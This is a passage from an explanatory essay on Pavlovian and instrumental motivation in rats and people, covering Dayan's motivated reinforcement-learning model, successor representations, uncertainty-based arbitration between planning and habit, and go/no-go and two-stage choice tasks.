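The other main evidence comes from Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A rat learns to press a lever for one reward, such as grain. Separately, with no lever available, it hears a tone before receiving a different reward, such as sugar. The experimenter then brings back the lever and occasionally plays the tone, but delivers no food. Dayan reports that animals work faster during such a signal even when it predicts a different reward from the one they are working for.

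The rat has never earned anything by pressing during the tone, so reward can't have linked the press to the tone. If the rat knows that pressing brings grain and that the tone signals sugar, the tone can't have raised the reward it expects from pressing either. Standard reinforcement learning has trouble explaining the tone's effect on pressing, because its algorithms choose between actions but don't specify how fast or hard the agent performs them. Assuming that the tone raises the value of the whole situation doesn't help, because this adds the same amount to the value of every action and leaves the choice unchanged.

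Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon had offered an explanation in 1967. They proposed that a signal for food activates a general motivational state that adds to the motivation for any action with a food reward, and that a signal for shock activates an opposing state that reduces it. But this explains only part of what experimenters find. Gilroy, Everett and Delamater (2014), in *Response-Outcome versus Outcome-Response Associations in Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer*, describe the version of the experiment now used most often, in which one lever earns sugar, another earns pellets, and each food has its own signal. A general state should increase pressing on both levers, but each signal mainly increases pressing on the lever that earns the food it signals.

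This outcome-specific transfer may not involve a separate motivational system. The signal could bring the sugar to mind, and the thought of sugar could then trigger the press that produces it. Theorists disagree about how the thought of sugar comes to trigger the press. Perhaps the rat already expects sugar when it presses in training, so the expectation becomes a cue for pressing. Or perhaps the rat learns that pressing leads to sugar and can use that link in reverse.

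Gilroy and colleagues compared these explanations in 32 rats. One group always earned pellets in one chamber and sugar in another, and the second group earned both foods in both chambers. The second group showed stronger outcome-specific transfer. If an expected food acts as a cue for pressing, the first group should have shown stronger transfer, because each chamber gave those rats a distinct food to expect while they pressed. The result fits the backwards link, since the chamber already predicted the food in the first group and those rats could learn less about the relation between the press and the food.

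Some psychologists explain transfer in people as reasoning. They propose that a participant takes the signal to mean that its outcome is available, and then chooses the key that earned that outcome. This explanation works less well when the signal predicts an outcome that neither key can earn.

So transfer between different rewards is the better evidence for a general Pavlovian motivation. But it does not imply that instrumental actions have a second motivation of their own, because a single store of values could both energise every action and guide the choice between them. To argue for two systems, we need to show that an experimenter can change one influence without changing the other.

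Corbit and Balleine (2003) came close to doing this by combining transfer with the two-action chain. According to Balleine and colleagues, a separately trained signal for food increased the second action but not the first, while incentive learning changed the first but not the second. In 2001, Corbit, Muir and Balleine found a similar separation in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives dopamine. Damage to its outer part, the shell, abolished transfer but left rats sensitive to devaluation. Damage to its core had the opposite effects.

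Rats with a damaged core still remembered what their actions produced, because their behavior changed when the experimenters weakened the link between an action and its food. They seem to have lost the ability to use the outcome's value. However, the anatomy does not divide neatly into Pavlovian and instrumental halves. Yin and colleagues cite other experiments in which damage to the core impaired the learning of Pavlovian approach, and they connect the core with preparatory responses and the shell with consummatory ones. If transfer is a preparatory effect, as its generality suggests, we would expect it to depend on the core.

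### Is the last action really Pavlovian?

Dickinson and Balleine interpret the chain experiment as showing that Pavlovian motivation mainly controls the second action. Rats don't naturally press levers or pull chains to food, and both actions worked equally well in either position, so the rats must have learned which movement to make from its consequences. The claim is more plausible if it concerns how often the rat performs the movement. The sight of the lever comes just before food, so it can act as a signal that invigorates pressing, and it loses that effect when the rat no longer wants the food.

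On this reading, Rescorla's result also requires the Pavlovian influence to be fairly specific. His rats performed one of two actions less often, although both led to food. A general loss of excitement would have reduced both actions, but a lever that signals a particular food could become less attractive while the chain remained attractive.

Balleine and colleagues also consider an explanation with only one kind of motivation. The last action is closest in time to the outcome, so the rat may associate it with the outcome's most noticeable features, such as the strong taste of sugar. It may associate the first action only with vaguer features. If illness makes the noticeable features unpleasant at once, the rat immediately performs the last action less often. When the rat tastes the sugar again, the vaguer features occur together with the unpleasant ones and become unpleasant too, so the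 rat also performs the first action less often.

That account can explain both illness experiments, and the devaluation results alone can't exclude it. It explains the result with the separately trained signal less easily, because a difference in which features the rat remembers doesn't obviously explain why the signal speeds up only the last action. A more direct test would leave the food and its signals unchanged but make the last action cancel the food. If the rats kept performing that action, as many of the pigeons kept pecking, the result would give the Pavlovian reading considerable support.

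Dickinson and Balleine's proposal also complicates the idea of habit. In Dayan's summary, long training brings the first action under Pavlovian control too, so a change in hunger affects it at once. Yet overtrained actions are supposed to persist when the outcome loses its value. Dayan notes that it is unclear whether habits are fully automatic or still open to Pavlovian motivation. If they are open to it, a rat's pressing could be unaffected by spoiling the food but still decrease when the rat is full.

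### The quarrel over dopamine

Dickinson and Balleine also suggested, partly on the basis of Kent Berridge's work, that only the Pavlovian system involves dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence and reported a new study of animals with depleted dopamine. They argued that dopamine gives rewards and their signals "incentive salience", the property of being wanted, and that it produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning of what predicts it.

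This threatened the best-known link between reinforcement learning and the brain, the resemblance between dopamine activity and δ. If instrumental choice doesn't depend on dopamine, animals can't be using the dopamine signal to learn which action to take. Berridge and Robinson's position was more damaging because they also denied that the signal has a role in learning predictions.

Later experiments support part of the suggestion. Drugs that block dopamine weaken transfer, and drugs that stimulate its receptors strengthen it. In 2011 researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles tested incentive learning with flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Slightly hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence for sugar, and then could learn that sugar is worth more to them when they are hungrier. Rats given the drug during this second experience still performed the first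 action more when later tested without the drug.

So rats can apparently learn what an outcome is worth without normal dopamine signalling. But an instrumental learner also has to know which action produces the outcome. The experiment did not test whether dopamine helps an animal learn this, which is the learning that δ drives in reinforcement learning, because the rats had already learned the chain before they got the drug.

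Yin and colleagues argue that the dopamine pathway to the nucleus accumbens is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directed action, and that learning such actions requires another region, the dorsal striatum. They cite an experiment by Cardinal and Cheung in which rats with damage to the accumbens core learned normally to press a lever for immediate food but had difficulty when the food was delayed. We might expect roughly this result if the core helps a learned prediction connect an action to a later reward. Because the dorsal striatum also receives dopamine, these results count against a single reward pathway more than against dopamine's role in learning actions.

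Reinforcement learning can also give dopamine an energising role. In *Cost Benefit Tonic Phasic*, Niv (2007) separates dopamine's brief bursts from its slow background level, and connects the background level with the net rate of reward. When that rate is higher, a rat loses more reward by pausing. A rat earning two pellets a minute loses a fifth of a pellet in a six-second pause, while one earning six pellets a minute loses three fifths. Hunger makes each pellet worth more, so a hungry rat should work faster at everything it does. This helps to explain why motivation affects the speed of actions as well as the choice between them. On its own, however, this account predicts that a full rat will slow down on both links of a chain, but the rats in the 1995 experiment slowed down only on the second.

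## Dayan's model of two interacting systems

In 2001 the theoretical neuroscientist Peter Dayan tried to fit Dickinson and Balleine's two motivational systems into reinforcement learning. His paper, *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the prediction error and its link to dopamine, but gives the learner a second way to estimate a situation's value.

In *Statistical Models of Conditioning* (1997), Dayan and Long had already admitted that their model did not separate preparing for an outcome from consuming it. They thought that a signal supports two kinds of prediction, one about how good or bad things will be and another about which outcome is coming. For example, a signal that expected food will not arrive can block learning about a shock, although missing food and a shock have little in common except that both are bad.

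### Whether to eat at all

Standard algorithms choose among several actions by comparing the rewards they lead to. Dayan complains that this leaves out a different kind of decision. A rat with a pellet in front of it has one natural action, which is to approach and eat. The rat must decide whether that is worth doing, which depends on whether it is hungry.

A modeller could turn this back into an ordinary choice by adding a "do nothing" action. Dayan grants that the difference might then seem trivial, but it matters when an animal's needs change. Suppose a rat has always been hungry and has learned that eating a pellet is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. When the rat is full for the first time, the stored values are still 1 and 0, so it eats. Adding fullness to the state description would not help, because the rat has no stored values for either action when full.

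Real rats can do better than this. In an experiment that Dayan describes, Berridge and Schulkin gave rats a sugar solution and a salt solution, one with an added bitter taste and the other with an added sour taste. They then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives and offered them the two added tastes in plain water. The rats preferred the taste that had accompanied the salt. They also showed signs of enjoying it, although they had disliked it before the training. The test contained no salt, so the rats could not have learned during it that salt was now good.

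A "do nothing" action doesn't explain Pavlovian-instrumental transfer either, because a tone that predicts some other food favours neither pressing nor doing nothing.

### Two routes to a value

Dayan's model has three parts: an evaluator, a habit system and an instrumental controller. The evaluator calculates state values in two ways.

The hard-wired route starts from an inborn mechanism that assigns food a value based on the animal's current need. This mechanism supplies the reward r in the prediction error. In stimulus substitution, a signal evokes a representation of the food it usually precedes, and the mechanism values that food as if it were present. The signal therefore loses value as soon as the rat is full.

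The plastic route is the learned value of standard reinforcement learning, which Dayan places in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, two brain regions involved in evaluating outcomes. It starts with some inborn biases, such as a liking for sweet tastes, and prediction errors then adjust it. The model requires this route because some learned values do not change with the animal's current needs. Dayan cites second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that predicts another signal for food, and keeps responding after the food has lost its value.

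The contributions of the two routes add up to the correct prediction, but the size of each depends on timing. Dayan modelled stimulus substitution with a Hebbian rule and a fading trace, so the hard-wired share is largest when the signal comes just before the food. The plastic route learns the rest. Suppose, for example, that the food is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0 to a full one, and that the hard-wired share halves with each time step back from the food.

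| Steps before the food | Hard-wired part | Learned part | Total when hungry | Total when first full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

A full rat should therefore still value the start of a chain of actions but lose interest near the end, as Balleine and colleagues found in 1995. The model also has a mechanism for incentive learning. When a full rat eats a pellet, the hard-wired route returns a low reward, and the resulting error lowers the pellet's learned value.

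A story about Dickinson shows the same effect of distance. He ate a watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he set out for more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a blog post that retells the story, proposes a similar division, in which predictions of bodily reactions such as nausea fade within a few seconds or a few steps, while predictions of general worth reach much further back. The post does not measure how fast either fades.

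Better evidence comes from purely classical conditioning. In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, Niv, Dayan and Joel describe an experiment by Holland and Straub, who measured several responses to a signal for food and then devalued the food. Only the responses closer to the food decreased. Distance from the outcome may therefore matter more than whether a response is Pavlovian or instrumental. This fits poorly with Dickinson and Balleine's division, but it is consistent with a hard-wired route that weakens with distance.

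### What makes a habit vigorous

Dayan's habit system covers inborn responses, such as approaching and eating food, as well as responses that practice has made automatic. The situation prompts an action, and the prediction error δ controls how vigorously the animal performs it.

Dayan's model explains transfer between different rewards. When a tone that predicts sugar comes on unexpectedly, it produces a positive prediction error, δ, which can energise whatever the rat is doing, including pressing a lever for grain. Dayan suggests that δ acts through the shell of the nucleus accumbens, where damage abolishes transfer.

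The same equation explains why a full rat might give up halfway. In the table above, a hungry rat's value stays at 1 when it moves one step closer to the food, so its error is 0. A full rat's error is 0.88 − 0.94 = −0.06 when it moves from four steps away to three, and 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 when it moves from two steps to one. If a negative δ reduces vigour, the full rat loses enthusiasm as it approaches the food.

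A salt experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas supports the idea of a general push. In the blog post's simplified account, rats could drink salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, a lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For the other group, the lever opened the plain-water door. The experimenters then made all the rats short of salt and tested them with the lever disconnected. The two groups pressed equally often, although only one had earned salt by pressing. But how much they pressed did depend on their lack of salt and on how many times they had tasted it in training. The chamber seems to have become a signal for salt, which made the rats more active without directing them to the right action.

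However, this general push is hard to derive from δ. The hungry rat in the table has an error of 0 at every step, because each step is as good as it expected. A sudden tone can produce a positive error, but a lever that is always present can't surprise a trained rat. The equation therefore explains a burst of effort better than an hour of steady pressing. Niv's average rate of reward suits steady pressing better, because it stays high even when the rat predicts every pellet.

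### How the best action loses its advantage

The instrumental controller handles the choice between actions. It learns the advantage of each action, A(x, a), where x is the situation and a is the action. It does so with an error of its own:

δA = δ − A(x, a)

After each action, the learner adds a fraction of δA to the stored advantage. The stored advantage stops changing once it equals the average δ after the action.

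In Dayan's simulation, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions. The useful action carried a small penalty and produced a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 three steps later. The useless action brought neither a penalty nor a reward. Dayan averaged the results over 2,000 runs. The useful action looked worse at first, because the learner met the penalty before it had learned about the reward. Its advantage then rose above zero and later fell back towards zero.

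It fell because an advantage measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. If we ignore the small penalty, the useful action is worth 0.9 and the useless one 0.

| How often the learner chooses the useful action | Value of the situation | Advantage of the useful action | Advantage of the useless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
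| Every time | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

If the learner chooses the useful action 90% of the time but still stores an advantage of 0.45 for it, the average δA after that action is 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36, which lowers the stored advantage. The action is as good as before, but it beats the average by only 0.09, because the average now mostly reflects that action.

Dayan calls this "the birth of the habit". When the learner takes the same action every time, it no longer has to choose between actions, and the value of the situation includes everything the action will bring. In this model, Pavlovian motivation then determines only whether the learner responds at all. It thus comes to drive an action that the rat first learned for its consequences, just as it drives an inborn response.

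Part of the situation's value comes from the hard-wired route, so the new habit should weaken as soon as the rat is full. The model has three stages. At first the rat knows little about where its action leads, then it acts on what it has learned about the consequences, and finally the situation drives the action directly.

### The successor representation

In the middle stage, eating pellets on a full stomach should affect whether an animal chooses an action that comes several steps before the food. A stored advantage can't produce this change by itself, so Dayan built part of the advantage from a successor representation, which he had introduced in 1993 in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*.

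A successor representation records where the learner can expect to go from each state, separately from what those places are worth. The number M(s, s′) is the expected count of future visits to state s′ for a learner that starts in state s and behaves as it usually does. Later visits count for less if there is a discount factor. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the reward in state s′, and the sum runs over all states. If food is the only reward, the value is the expected number of visits to the food multiplied by what the food is worth.

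The learner can acquire M by a temporal-difference rule that predicts visits instead of rewards:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + η[I(s, s′) + γM(next, s′) − M(s, s′)]

I(s, s′) is 1 if s and s′ are the same state and 0 otherwise, η is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor. As with ordinary values, the information spreads backwards from the food one step at a time.

In Dayan's simulation, the useful action leads to the reward 0.9 times on average. If that reward is a pellet worth 1, the action is worth 0.9. Suppose a full rat then eats some free pellets and learns that they are now worth 0.2. The action's value drops to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, even though the rat has not performed it since.

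A planner would reach the same answer, but it differs from a successor representation when the world changes instead of the rat's appetite. Suppose a rat has learned to pull a chain that makes a lever available, and then to press the lever for food. The experimenter puts the rat directly in front of the lever and lets it learn that pressing no longer produces food. A rat that plans would know the next time it saw the chain that pulling it was pointless. With a successor representation, the stored count of visits from the chain to the food would stay high until the rat pulled the chain again. The successor representation is therefore a compromise between stored values and planning, because it takes little computation to use but is slow to reflect some changes.

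*The Successor Representation as a model of behavioural flexibility* (2017) reports that the successor representation explains several kinds of flexible behaviour better than standard model-free and model-based learners do, based on three sets of experimental data.

### A window for changing the rat's mind

Dayan estimated that re-exposure to the food would affect the simulated choice from roughly iteration 25 to iteration 75. An iteration is a unit of the simulation, so these numbers do not translate into sessions with a rat.

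The advantage suggests why there should be a window. The successor representation's part of it is the number of extra visits to the food that the action brings, multiplied by the food's worth. Early in training, the learner has not yet discovered that the action leads to food. When it chooses the useful action half the time, the extra visits come to 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so a fall in the food's worth from 1 to 0.2 reduces this part from 0.45 to 0.09. When it chooses the action 99% of the time, the extra visits are only 0.009, and the same fall hardly changes it.

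Averages over 2,000 runs don't show how long the window lasts for a single learner, which might switch abruptly. Dayan's curves also show the size of each component during learning, not what a full learner would do in a test.

The choice rule poses a deeper difficulty. When the useful action's advantage is 0, the useless action's is −0.90, so the gap between them is still 0.90. If the learner compares the two actions and calculates both advantages from the food's current worth, the gap shrinks to 0.18 after re-exposure however long the training has lasted, and the window never closes. It closes only if the learner judges the usual action alone, by checking whether it is better than average. Dayan allows for this by suggesting that an animal might propose actions one at a time and test the advantage of each. But he did not simulate the final change of control, and he wrote that the creation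 of habits as the best advantage goes to zero remained to be explored.

Rats seem to have something like a window. According to Niv and colleagues, Dickinson's group reported in 1995 that after moderate training, full rats pressed less if they had already eaten pellets when full. After long training, full rats pressed somewhat less than hungry ones whether or not they had eaten pellets when full. Dayan's model predicts both results, and he drew on them when he built it.

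Two further results from the same series fit less well. Long training made rats resistant to re-exposure because they had eaten more pellets while hungry, not because they had practised more at the lever. Re-exposure worked again when the experimenters gave overtrained rats more pellets on a full stomach. A vanished advantage explains neither result, because its loss depends on how regularly the rat chooses the action. The plastic route may explain them better, since many hungry meals could set the learned worth of a pellet so firmly that a few pellets on a full stomach would not change it.

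### Do habits follow hunger?

Dayan's model requires habits to respond to Pavlovian motivation, but a footnote in his paper leaves open whether they do. A response that weakened as soon as its outcome lost value would not count as a habit under the usual test.

Dayan and Balleine set out the model more fully in *Neuron* in 2002. Niv and colleagues cite that article for two claims. The first is that a need such as hunger directly controls extensively trained actions, as it does Pavlovian responses. The second is that after long training, a stimulus triggers the response largely regardless of the outcome's value. The two claims are compatible if hunger can change a response without changing how much the rat values the food it is working for.

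Niv and colleagues tested this. They point out that making a hungry rat full is a poor experiment, because three explanations predict that it will press less. The rat may want the food less, it may have less drive to do anything, or being full may make the situation feel unlike the one in which it learned to press, so that the situation triggers the habit more weakly. Changing the kind of need can separate these explanations.

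In their first experiment, 13 hungry rats pressed a lever for sugar solution over 15 sessions on an interval schedule. The experimenters then tested the rats without sugar, seven of them thirsty and six hungry. The thirsty rats pressed less, even though sugar solution relieves both hunger and thirst and the two groups later drank similar amounts of it. This supports the third explanation, because the thirsty rats' only obvious disadvantage was that their bodies felt different than in training.

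In the second experiment, 19 rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty learned to press for either sugar pellets or sugar solution. Thirst later made rats drink more of the solution but not eat more of the pellets. If a habit depends on the value of its outcome, thirst should have made the rats trained with solution press more, but neither group did. Niv and colleagues conclude that thirst increased the rats' general drive, while the unfamiliar state weakened the habit by about the same amount.

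That explanation could fit almost any result, because it combines two opposite effects of unknown size. Each group also had only four or five rats, and the experimenters assumed that their training method had produced habits without using devaluation to check. Still, the results count against a version of Dayan's model in which thirst directly strengthens a habit that produces a drink.

These results are less damaging to the hard-wired route itself. Before the tests, the experimenters put the rats in the chamber for three 20-minute sessions without the lever or food, so that the chamber would stop predicting food. This removed much of the Pavlovian value that Dayan's habit system depends on. The rats also had to go from the lever to the food magazine, so the press was not the last action before the sugar. Visits to the magazine did tend to follow the outcome's new worth, although the differences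 were not statistically significant.

Dayan's later work moved away from the idea that habits respond to the worth of a particular food. In a 2005 model that he built with colleagues, habits rest on stored values that don't change when the food's worth suddenly changes. Niv, Joel and Dayan (2006), in *A normative perspective on motivation*, then proposed that habits can direct behaviour properly only in the states of need in which the animal learned them. A new need can still energise a habit, whichever outcome the habit produces, so a thirsty rat might press faster for dry pellets as well as for sugar solution.

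## How control is divided between the systems

An animal that can both plan and use stored values will sometimes get two different values for the same action. For example, once a rat no longer wants the food it gets by pressing a lever, planning gives the press a value of 0, while the stored value is still high. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that each system estimates how uncertain its own value is, and the animal acts on the less uncertain one.

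### The surer system acts

In this model, uncertainty means ignorance of the true value, not randomness in the outcome. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet on half of all presses, and a rat begins by treating every possible probability of a pellet as equally likely. After 5 pellets in 10 presses, the rat's estimate is 0.5, with a variance (the expected squared error) of about 0.019. After 50 pellets in 100 presses, the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance has fallen to about 0.002. The rat now knows the probability much more precisely, although the outcome of the next press is as unpredictable as before.

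In the simulated task, a rat presses a lever to release food and then enters the magazine to get it. Both systems' value estimates start out equally uncertain. The planner learns more from each trial because it recalculates every value from its model. Once the model includes food in the magazine, the value of pressing the lever rises too. The store passes the same information back one step at a time, so it needs more trials to reach the same certainty.

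Both systems allow for changes in the task by giving older observations progressively less weight, so their uncertainty, measured as variance, levels off above zero.

Planning also introduces errors, because looking ahead through many possible futures takes time and memory, and in practice a planner has to ignore some of the branches. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as noise that adds variance with every step of the search. Using the store adds almost no such noise because it only requires looking up a number.

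The variances below are invented, but they show how control can shift between the systems. The lever press is two search steps from the food, and each step adds 0.003 to the variance.

| Rewarded trials | Planner's ignorance | Planner's search noise | Planner's total variance | Store's variance | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.035 | Planner |
| 25 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.018 | Planner |
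| 100 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.008 | Store |

After 100 trials the planner still has better information, but the noise in its calculation outweighs that advantage. Magazine entry takes only one search step, so if the other numbers stayed the same, the planner's variance would be 0.007, just below the store's 0.008, and the planner would keep control. A rat with two actions that earn different foods gets less practice with each. If that left the planner with 0.006 of ignorance and the store with a variance of 0.014, the planner's total variance, including calculation noise, would be 0.012, and it would keep control even of the lever press.

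In the simulations, long training made the lever press insensitive to devaluation. It did not have this effect on magazine entry, or on lever pressing in the task with two actions and two foods. Experiments with rats had already found this pattern, although the evidence on magazine entry was weak. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the difference was significant only when they pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

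Other lesions provide better evidence for two controllers. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which Daw and colleagues identify with the store, stay sensitive to devaluation no matter how long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Both groups still press the lever, so each system can apparently control lever pressing without the other.

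The shift to habit depends entirely on the search noise. Without it, the planner in the table would have the more certain estimates at every stage, and habits would never form. Since the noise is an assumption, a modeller can reduce it when long training fails to produce habits, as often happens, and increase it when habits appear early. The simulated task consists of separate trials with one press each, so it can't represent the difference between ratio and interval schedules, which affects how real rats respond to devaluation.

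A riskier prediction concerns incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine held that full rats keep performing the first action of a chain because their planner has an out-of-date value for the pellet. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the store controls the first action, and that eating pellets while full makes the planner's estimates certain enough for it to take over. If Daw and colleagues are right, full rats with a damaged store should perform the first action less, even if they have never tasted the pellets while full. On Dickinson and Balleine's account, these rats would still need to taste the pellets while full before they cut back.

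### What people do after a rare event

A devaluation experiment usually tests each animal once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a choice task that repeats a similar test throughout. Each of 17 people completed about 200 trials, which began with a choice between two Tibetan characters. Choosing one character (A) led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen the other 30%. For the other character (B), the percentages were reversed. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

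The rare transitions separate planning from stored values. Suppose a person chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. If the win raises the worth of the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.6 while pink stays at 0.5, a planner makes this calculation:

Value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to B, the more reliable route to blue. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A came before the win.

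| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats its first choice | Repeats its first choice |
| Common transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats its first choice | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Tends to switch | Repeats its first choice |

The results showed signs of both model-free and model-based learning. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that blends the values from the two methods. The median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones, but the weights varied considerably between people.

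This is evidence that both kinds of value affect choice, but not that uncertainty determines which one is used. Under the 2005 rule, one system controls each decision, whereas the fitted model mixes both in every choice, in proportions that stay fixed throughout the experiment. Brain scans also made it harder to treat the systems as strictly separate, because activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, also reflected model-based values, and did so more in people whose choices were more model-based.

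### Muddled planners

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) argued that people may only seem to mix the two methods. They kept the task's probabilities but replaced its abstract instructions with a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship that explained the rare transitions. The median weight on model-based values was 0.76 for the 21 people given the carpet story and 0.79 for the 24 given the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people.

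In a later blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers recall an earlier experiment in which rewards had negative effects that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions. They did not expect the new version to remove the evidence of model-free learning.

A planner with a wrong idea of the task can produce that evidence by itself. One of Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated planners learned at a rate of 0.8 after common transitions but only 0.2 after rare ones. The difference between its values for A and B is 0.4 times the difference between its values for pink and blue. If both screens start at 0.5, a win on pink after choosing A raises pink by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which puts A ahead by 0.16. A win on blue after the same choice raises blue by only 0.1, which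 puts A behind by 0.04. On average, a win therefore favours A by 0.06, and the standard analysis treats such an effect as model-free. With equal learning rates, the two effects would cancel.

A model-free learner can also be mistaken for a planner. It could treat "the last win was on blue" as a separate situation and learn that choosing B tends to be rewarded there. It would then switch to B after a rare win, as a planner would, without calculating where B leads.

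In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that people given detailed instructions show little, if any, simple model-free influence. That describes instructed people well, but Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) found something different when participants had to learn a simplified task, with one choice per trial, from experience and almost no explanation. In the first session of 300 trials, 67 healthy volunteers tended to repeat whatever had preceded a win, with no clear effect of whether the transition was common or rare. By the third session, only 10 of them showed significant signs of planning. Planning increased sharply after the experimenters explained the task.

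Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also fitted three planners with mistaken beliefs, and all three explained the uninstructed choices worse than the traditional models did. Other mistaken beliefs might do better, but confusion alone no longer seems to explain all model-free behaviour. The volunteers had also learned something about the transitions that they did not use in their choices. In the first session, they already pressed the second key faster after a common transition (about 399 milliseconds) than after a rare one (about 514 milliseconds).

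This order is a problem for the 2005 model, in which planning comes first and stored values take over later. Most of these people started with the model-free pattern, and a few began to plan after hundreds of trials. However, the simulated planner has an advantage over them because it starts with a list of the situations in the task and only has to learn how they are connected.

People may also plan less when planning brings little reward. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that the original task gives people little incentive to plan, and uses data from a newer version with a larger payoff. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn when planning is worthwhile, and conclude that people divide control according to the demands of the environment. A rule that compares only uncertainties leaves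 out the payoff from planning. Mixed behaviour is still a common result. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports an average model-based weight of 0.63 in research on alcohol use disorder.

### Acting to win and holding still to avoid loss

The weight ω in the pigeon model describes a different division of control, between instrumental actions and a built-in Pavlovian response. Experimenters study this division in people using tasks in which the correct response is sometimes to press a key ("go") and sometimes to do nothing ("no-go").

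In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012), Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues showed 47 people four abstract pictures, 60 times each. After each picture, a circle appeared on one side of the screen, and the person could press the key for that side or hold still. People could win £1 with two of the pictures and lose £1 with the other two. In each pair, pressing was correct for one picture and holding still for the other. People had to learn the correct responses by trial and error, and a correct response brought the better result only 80% of the time.

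Participants learned to press more successfully to win than to avoid a loss, and the reverse was true for holding still. Neither a general preference for pressing nor the extra effort of finding the circle can explain this reversal. Only 26 of the 47 participants counted as learners, which required responding correctly on at least 80% of trials for every picture in the second half and on 60% over the whole experiment.

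Guitart-Masip and colleagues explained the choices with three influences:

Tendency to press = Q(press) + b + πV

Tendency to hold still = Q(hold still)

Here b is a constant preference for pressing, V is the average result the person has come to expect from the picture, and the weight π sets the strength of the Pavlovian influence. V is positive for pictures that predict wins, which encourages pressing, and negative for pictures that predict losses, which discourages it.

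Suppose, for illustration, that b = 0.2 and π = 0.5, and that a person knows the payoffs and has so far always responded correctly. For the win picture that requires holding still, V is then 0.8. The tendency to press is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, equal to the tendency to hold still. As the person does better, V rises and holding still becomes harder. The table shows this calculation alongside success rates from a later drug study with a similar design, *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*.

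| Correct response | Lead of the correct response in the example | Successful trials in the later study |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 1.2 | 94% |
| Press to avoid loss | 0.7 | 82% |
| Hold still to avoid loss | 0.5 | 79% |
| Hold still to win | 0 | 54% |

The order is the same in both columns, although other values of b and π would change the leads. People who press when they should hold still to win are making the same mistake as pigeons on an omission schedule.

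A bias in learning could also explain the effect, without the Pavlovian interpretation. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, cite work by Swart and colleagues in which people learned faster from rewarded presses than from rewarded inaction. If people find it harder to credit a win to inaction, they will do badly at holding still for a win even if the picture doesn't push them to press. Swart and colleagues found that such learning biases account for at least part of the effect.

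The effect may also need a cue that signals both the required response and the possible result. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* describes a task without such cues, in which people had to stop one response and make another. Reward and punishment had much the same effect in that task.

### When actions seem to make no difference

Models of this kind usually treat the Pavlovian weight as a fixed number for each person. Dorfman and Gershman instead derive it from the person's experience. In their model, the learner keeps a Pavlovian prediction of reward, θₛ, which depends only on the signal, and an instrumental prediction, θₛₐ, which depends on both the signal and the action.

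If actions affect the outcome, only the instrumental prediction can capture this. If they don't, it is a liability, because it divides the same experience between two actions and can mistake a run of luck for a real difference. The learner should therefore trust the simpler prediction when outcomes are uncontrollable. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that they are. The update depends on what happens:

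After a win: L ← L + log(θₛ / θₛₐ)

After no win: L ← L + log((1 − θₛ) / (1 − θₛₐ))

So L falls whenever the instrumental prediction gave the actual result a higher probability than the Pavlovian one did. The Pavlovian weight w is the probability that outcomes are uncontrollable:

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ)

Value of pressing = wθₛ + (1 − w)θₛₐ for pressing

Value of holding still = (1 − w)θₛₐ for holding still

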